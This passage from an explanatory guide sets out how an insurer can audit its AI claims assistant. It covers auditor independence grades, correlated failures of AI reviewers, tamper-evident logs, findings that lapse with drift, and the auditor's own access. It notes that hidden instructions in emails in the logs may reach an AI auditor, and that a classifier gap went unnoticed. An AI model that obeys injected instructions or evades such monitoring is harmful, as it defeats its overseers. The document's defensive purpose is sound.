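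Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may gain if companies adopt the proposal.

An assurance level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the quality of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

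### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade three kinds of auditor independence, each from 0 to 3. They argue that the usual yes-or-no test, whether an auditor has a conflict of interest, is too crude when AI systems are being audited or are carrying out the audit.

| Grade | Principal (P): who controls the auditor? | Substrate (S): what does an AI auditor share with the system? | Evidence (E): who could have altered the records undetected? |
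|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people under review | The same model | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Fewer components | The provider, because it controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Fewer still, as with a trusted weaker model | Only someone who falsified them before committing them to a tamper-evident log |
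| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, because a person or a fixed program repeats the check | Nobody, unless the hardware that produced them is compromised |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit gets a 0 if its only evidence is the agent's own account of what it did, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

The substrate grades apply to reviewers the same beta-factor model used earlier for controls that fail together. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, and 9 of those 10 percentage points are due to the AI model it runs on, a hundred copies of it would still miss at least 9%.

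Choosing a model from another vendor may help less than hoped, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. They also cite an older experiment in which 27 program versions, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

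They report that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Those assumptions largely determine the result, since 10% × 60% is 6%. Their finding that such an audit detects nothing in half the classes of fault is more robust, because it holds whatever values are chosen for those two assumptions.

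#### Authentic evidence about part of a system

Even genuine records can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a checking service that made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading stopped at exactly the tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page.

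They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditors excluded and why. They keep this information separate from the grade, which measures neither coverage nor the quality of the questions. They say a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only well-attested but irrelevant findings.

### Three audits compared

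Neither paper grades an insurer, so the placements below are judgements. The team that runs the claims assistant does the self-assessment. The vendor's tool checks the insurer's settings against fixed rules. The outside review is a six-week test by a firm the insurer pays. All three rely on ordinary logs from the insurer or its provider.

| Audit | Assurance level | P | S | E | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
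| Internal self-assessment | Below AAL-1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Vendor's tool | Below AAL-1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside review | About AAL-1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The tool's P grade falls to 0 if the vendor uses it to assess the vendor's own platform, because that is a self-review. Any of the three would also get an S of 0 if it relied on the claims assistant's model to decide whether the claims assistant was safe.

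The outside review gets the same grade as the tool because somebody at the insurer or its provider could have altered the logs. The insurer could fix this fairly cheaply by sending an outside party a hash of each new batch of log entries, so that later changes would show. That would raise E, and the overall grade, to 2. The firm also tried to break the controls, while the tool only read their settings. This difference is important, but a reader needs both scales to see it because the grades are equal.

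METR's October review would fall below AAL-1, because the reviewers read a report and ran no tests for it. Its P grade would be at most 2, because METR had no enforceable right of access, and its E grade at most 1, because Anthropic supplied all the evidence. The reviewers' reasoning could still be sound, but with grades this low, their agreement can add only limited confidence.

### When a finding should lapse

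Drift is change in a system since it was last checked. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be automatically flagged or downgraded.

After a change, the insurer can reopen only the findings that the change affects. It shouldn't repeat the whole audit each time, or it would never finish.

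| Change | What to reopen | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Every path through the agent, and the worst it can do before another check | Findings about agents that cannot reach the tool |
| New model version | Tests of behaviour, such as resistance to hidden instructions | Scripted tests of what the database refuses |
| New permission | The connection, and every path that includes it | The check on the caller's identity |
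| New vendor | All the vendor's claims, the contract and the places where data goes | The insurer's own limits on what may leave |

Some changes are hard to classify, because a vendor may update a model without changing its name, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new review. A finding can also become outdated when the insurer has changed nothing, such as when a stronger attacking model appears, so each finding needs an expiry date too.

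Regular tests are also needed because controls can fail unnoticed. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a safety classifier had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a control is equally likely to fail on any day, a yearly test leaves the failure in place for six months on average and a monthly test for about two weeks, assuming the test detects it.

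### Collecting evidence automatically

An organisation can repeat checks that often only if it automates them. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that runs checks continuously. Programs called probes use short-lived, read-only credentials to check whether controls exist and have the right settings. They don't collect source code, prompts or personal data. A separate agent searches the activity records of AI applications for systems that nobody registered. A language model turns the results into reports for the board.

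Such a system could replace a lot of tedious work. Bandara and colleagues estimate that a traditional compliance audit typically takes more than 100 person-hours of collecting screenshots, settings and policy documents by hand. A program can also detect a changed setting by the next day.

The agent would be less useful for discovering unapproved AI than the paper implies, because it finds only systems whose activity reaches the monitoring services it reads. It could miss a developer's script that uses a personal key and sends no records to those services. The probes also only examine settings, so somebody still has to attempt the forbidden actions and talk to the staff.

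Another weakness is that the language model writes the board reports from controls that passed. This keeps sensitive data out of the text, but a board needs to know about failed controls even more.

*AI Trust OS* is a conceptual framework, and its own designers evaluate it on governance coverage, discovery accuracy, evidence integrity and compliance. One of them gives a contact address for the founders of what appears to be a compliance product, which suggests a commercial interest. The short-lived credentials are a good idea regardless, but before relying on the discovery part, a company should test it on systems deliberately left off the company's own list.

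### The auditor's own access

An automated auditor can become one of the weakest points in the system because it needs access to everything it checks. Maiti's audit agent, for example, had access to all nine of the company's machines. Read-only access is safer, but a program that can read the insurer's old settings file can obtain the claims assistant's credential and use it to make changes. An attacker who obtained the auditor's findings would also have a list of open gaps.

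If the auditor is an AI agent, the logs it reads may contain a stranger's email with a hidden instruction. If the agent can also read sensitive systems and send reports, it breaks Meta's Rule of Two.

A safer design separates collecting evidence from analysing it. Simple programs without a language model collect the evidence, each with a temporary credential for one system. The model that analyses the evidence has no credentials and cannot send anything outside the company. Tests that change something, such as revoking a credential, use dummy accounts. The insurer should ask the same five questions about the auditor's connections as about any others, and keep the auditor's logs where the auditor cannot alter them.

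Outside auditors are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Its security matters more now that it has employee-like access at Anthropic.

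### When to stop

No audit can prove that no gap remains, so the insurer needs a rule for stopping. It should set the rule before the work starts, because a team that decides as it goes may stop at the first reassuring result. A reasonable rule is to stop when all of these are true:

1. Somebody has tested, and not just reviewed, the controls on every known path to a loss that the insurer could not survive.
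2. The best remaining place to look would uncover less expected loss per day than a day of auditing costs.
3. Every blank field on the map has an answer or appears in the report as a finding.

Suppose an audit day costs $2,000. By the earlier estimates, a day on the package mirror would uncover $15,000 of expected yearly loss, so it is worth the money. A day on the vendor cache would uncover $250 of expected yearly loss, or $750 in total if a gap there would otherwise last three years, which is still less than the audit costs.

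The team should pause the search sooner if the same people make the repairs, because half a day spent blocking uploads to the mirror would remove $250,000 of expected yearly loss, far more than any day of searching could uncover. The team should stop immediately if a test harms an outsider or reveals a real intruder.

More time won't help if a vendor refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification. At a minimum, the insurer should record the control as unverified rather than passed.

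### What the report should state

METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An ordinary company's audit report can be just as open about its limits. It should state:

- the main conclusion, in a sentence that a test could have proved false
- what the auditors examined, how many components they think are missing, and what they excluded and why
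- what they could see and try, and what anyone refused them
- who chose and paid them, and who could edit or block the report
- the method and date behind each finding
- how many deliberately planted gaps they found, and how many false alarms they raised
- what the published version leaves out, and whether the conclusions depend on it
- which gaps remain open, with an owner and a deadline for each
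- which changes would reopen each finding, and when it expires anyway

For the insurer, "no serious gaps found" might then become: "Between 2 and 20 November, three testers with an agent's account in the test environment tried to change the bank account on an invented claim and failed. They did not test the vendor's systems. This finding lapses on 20 May, or earlier if the assistant gets a new model, tool or permission."
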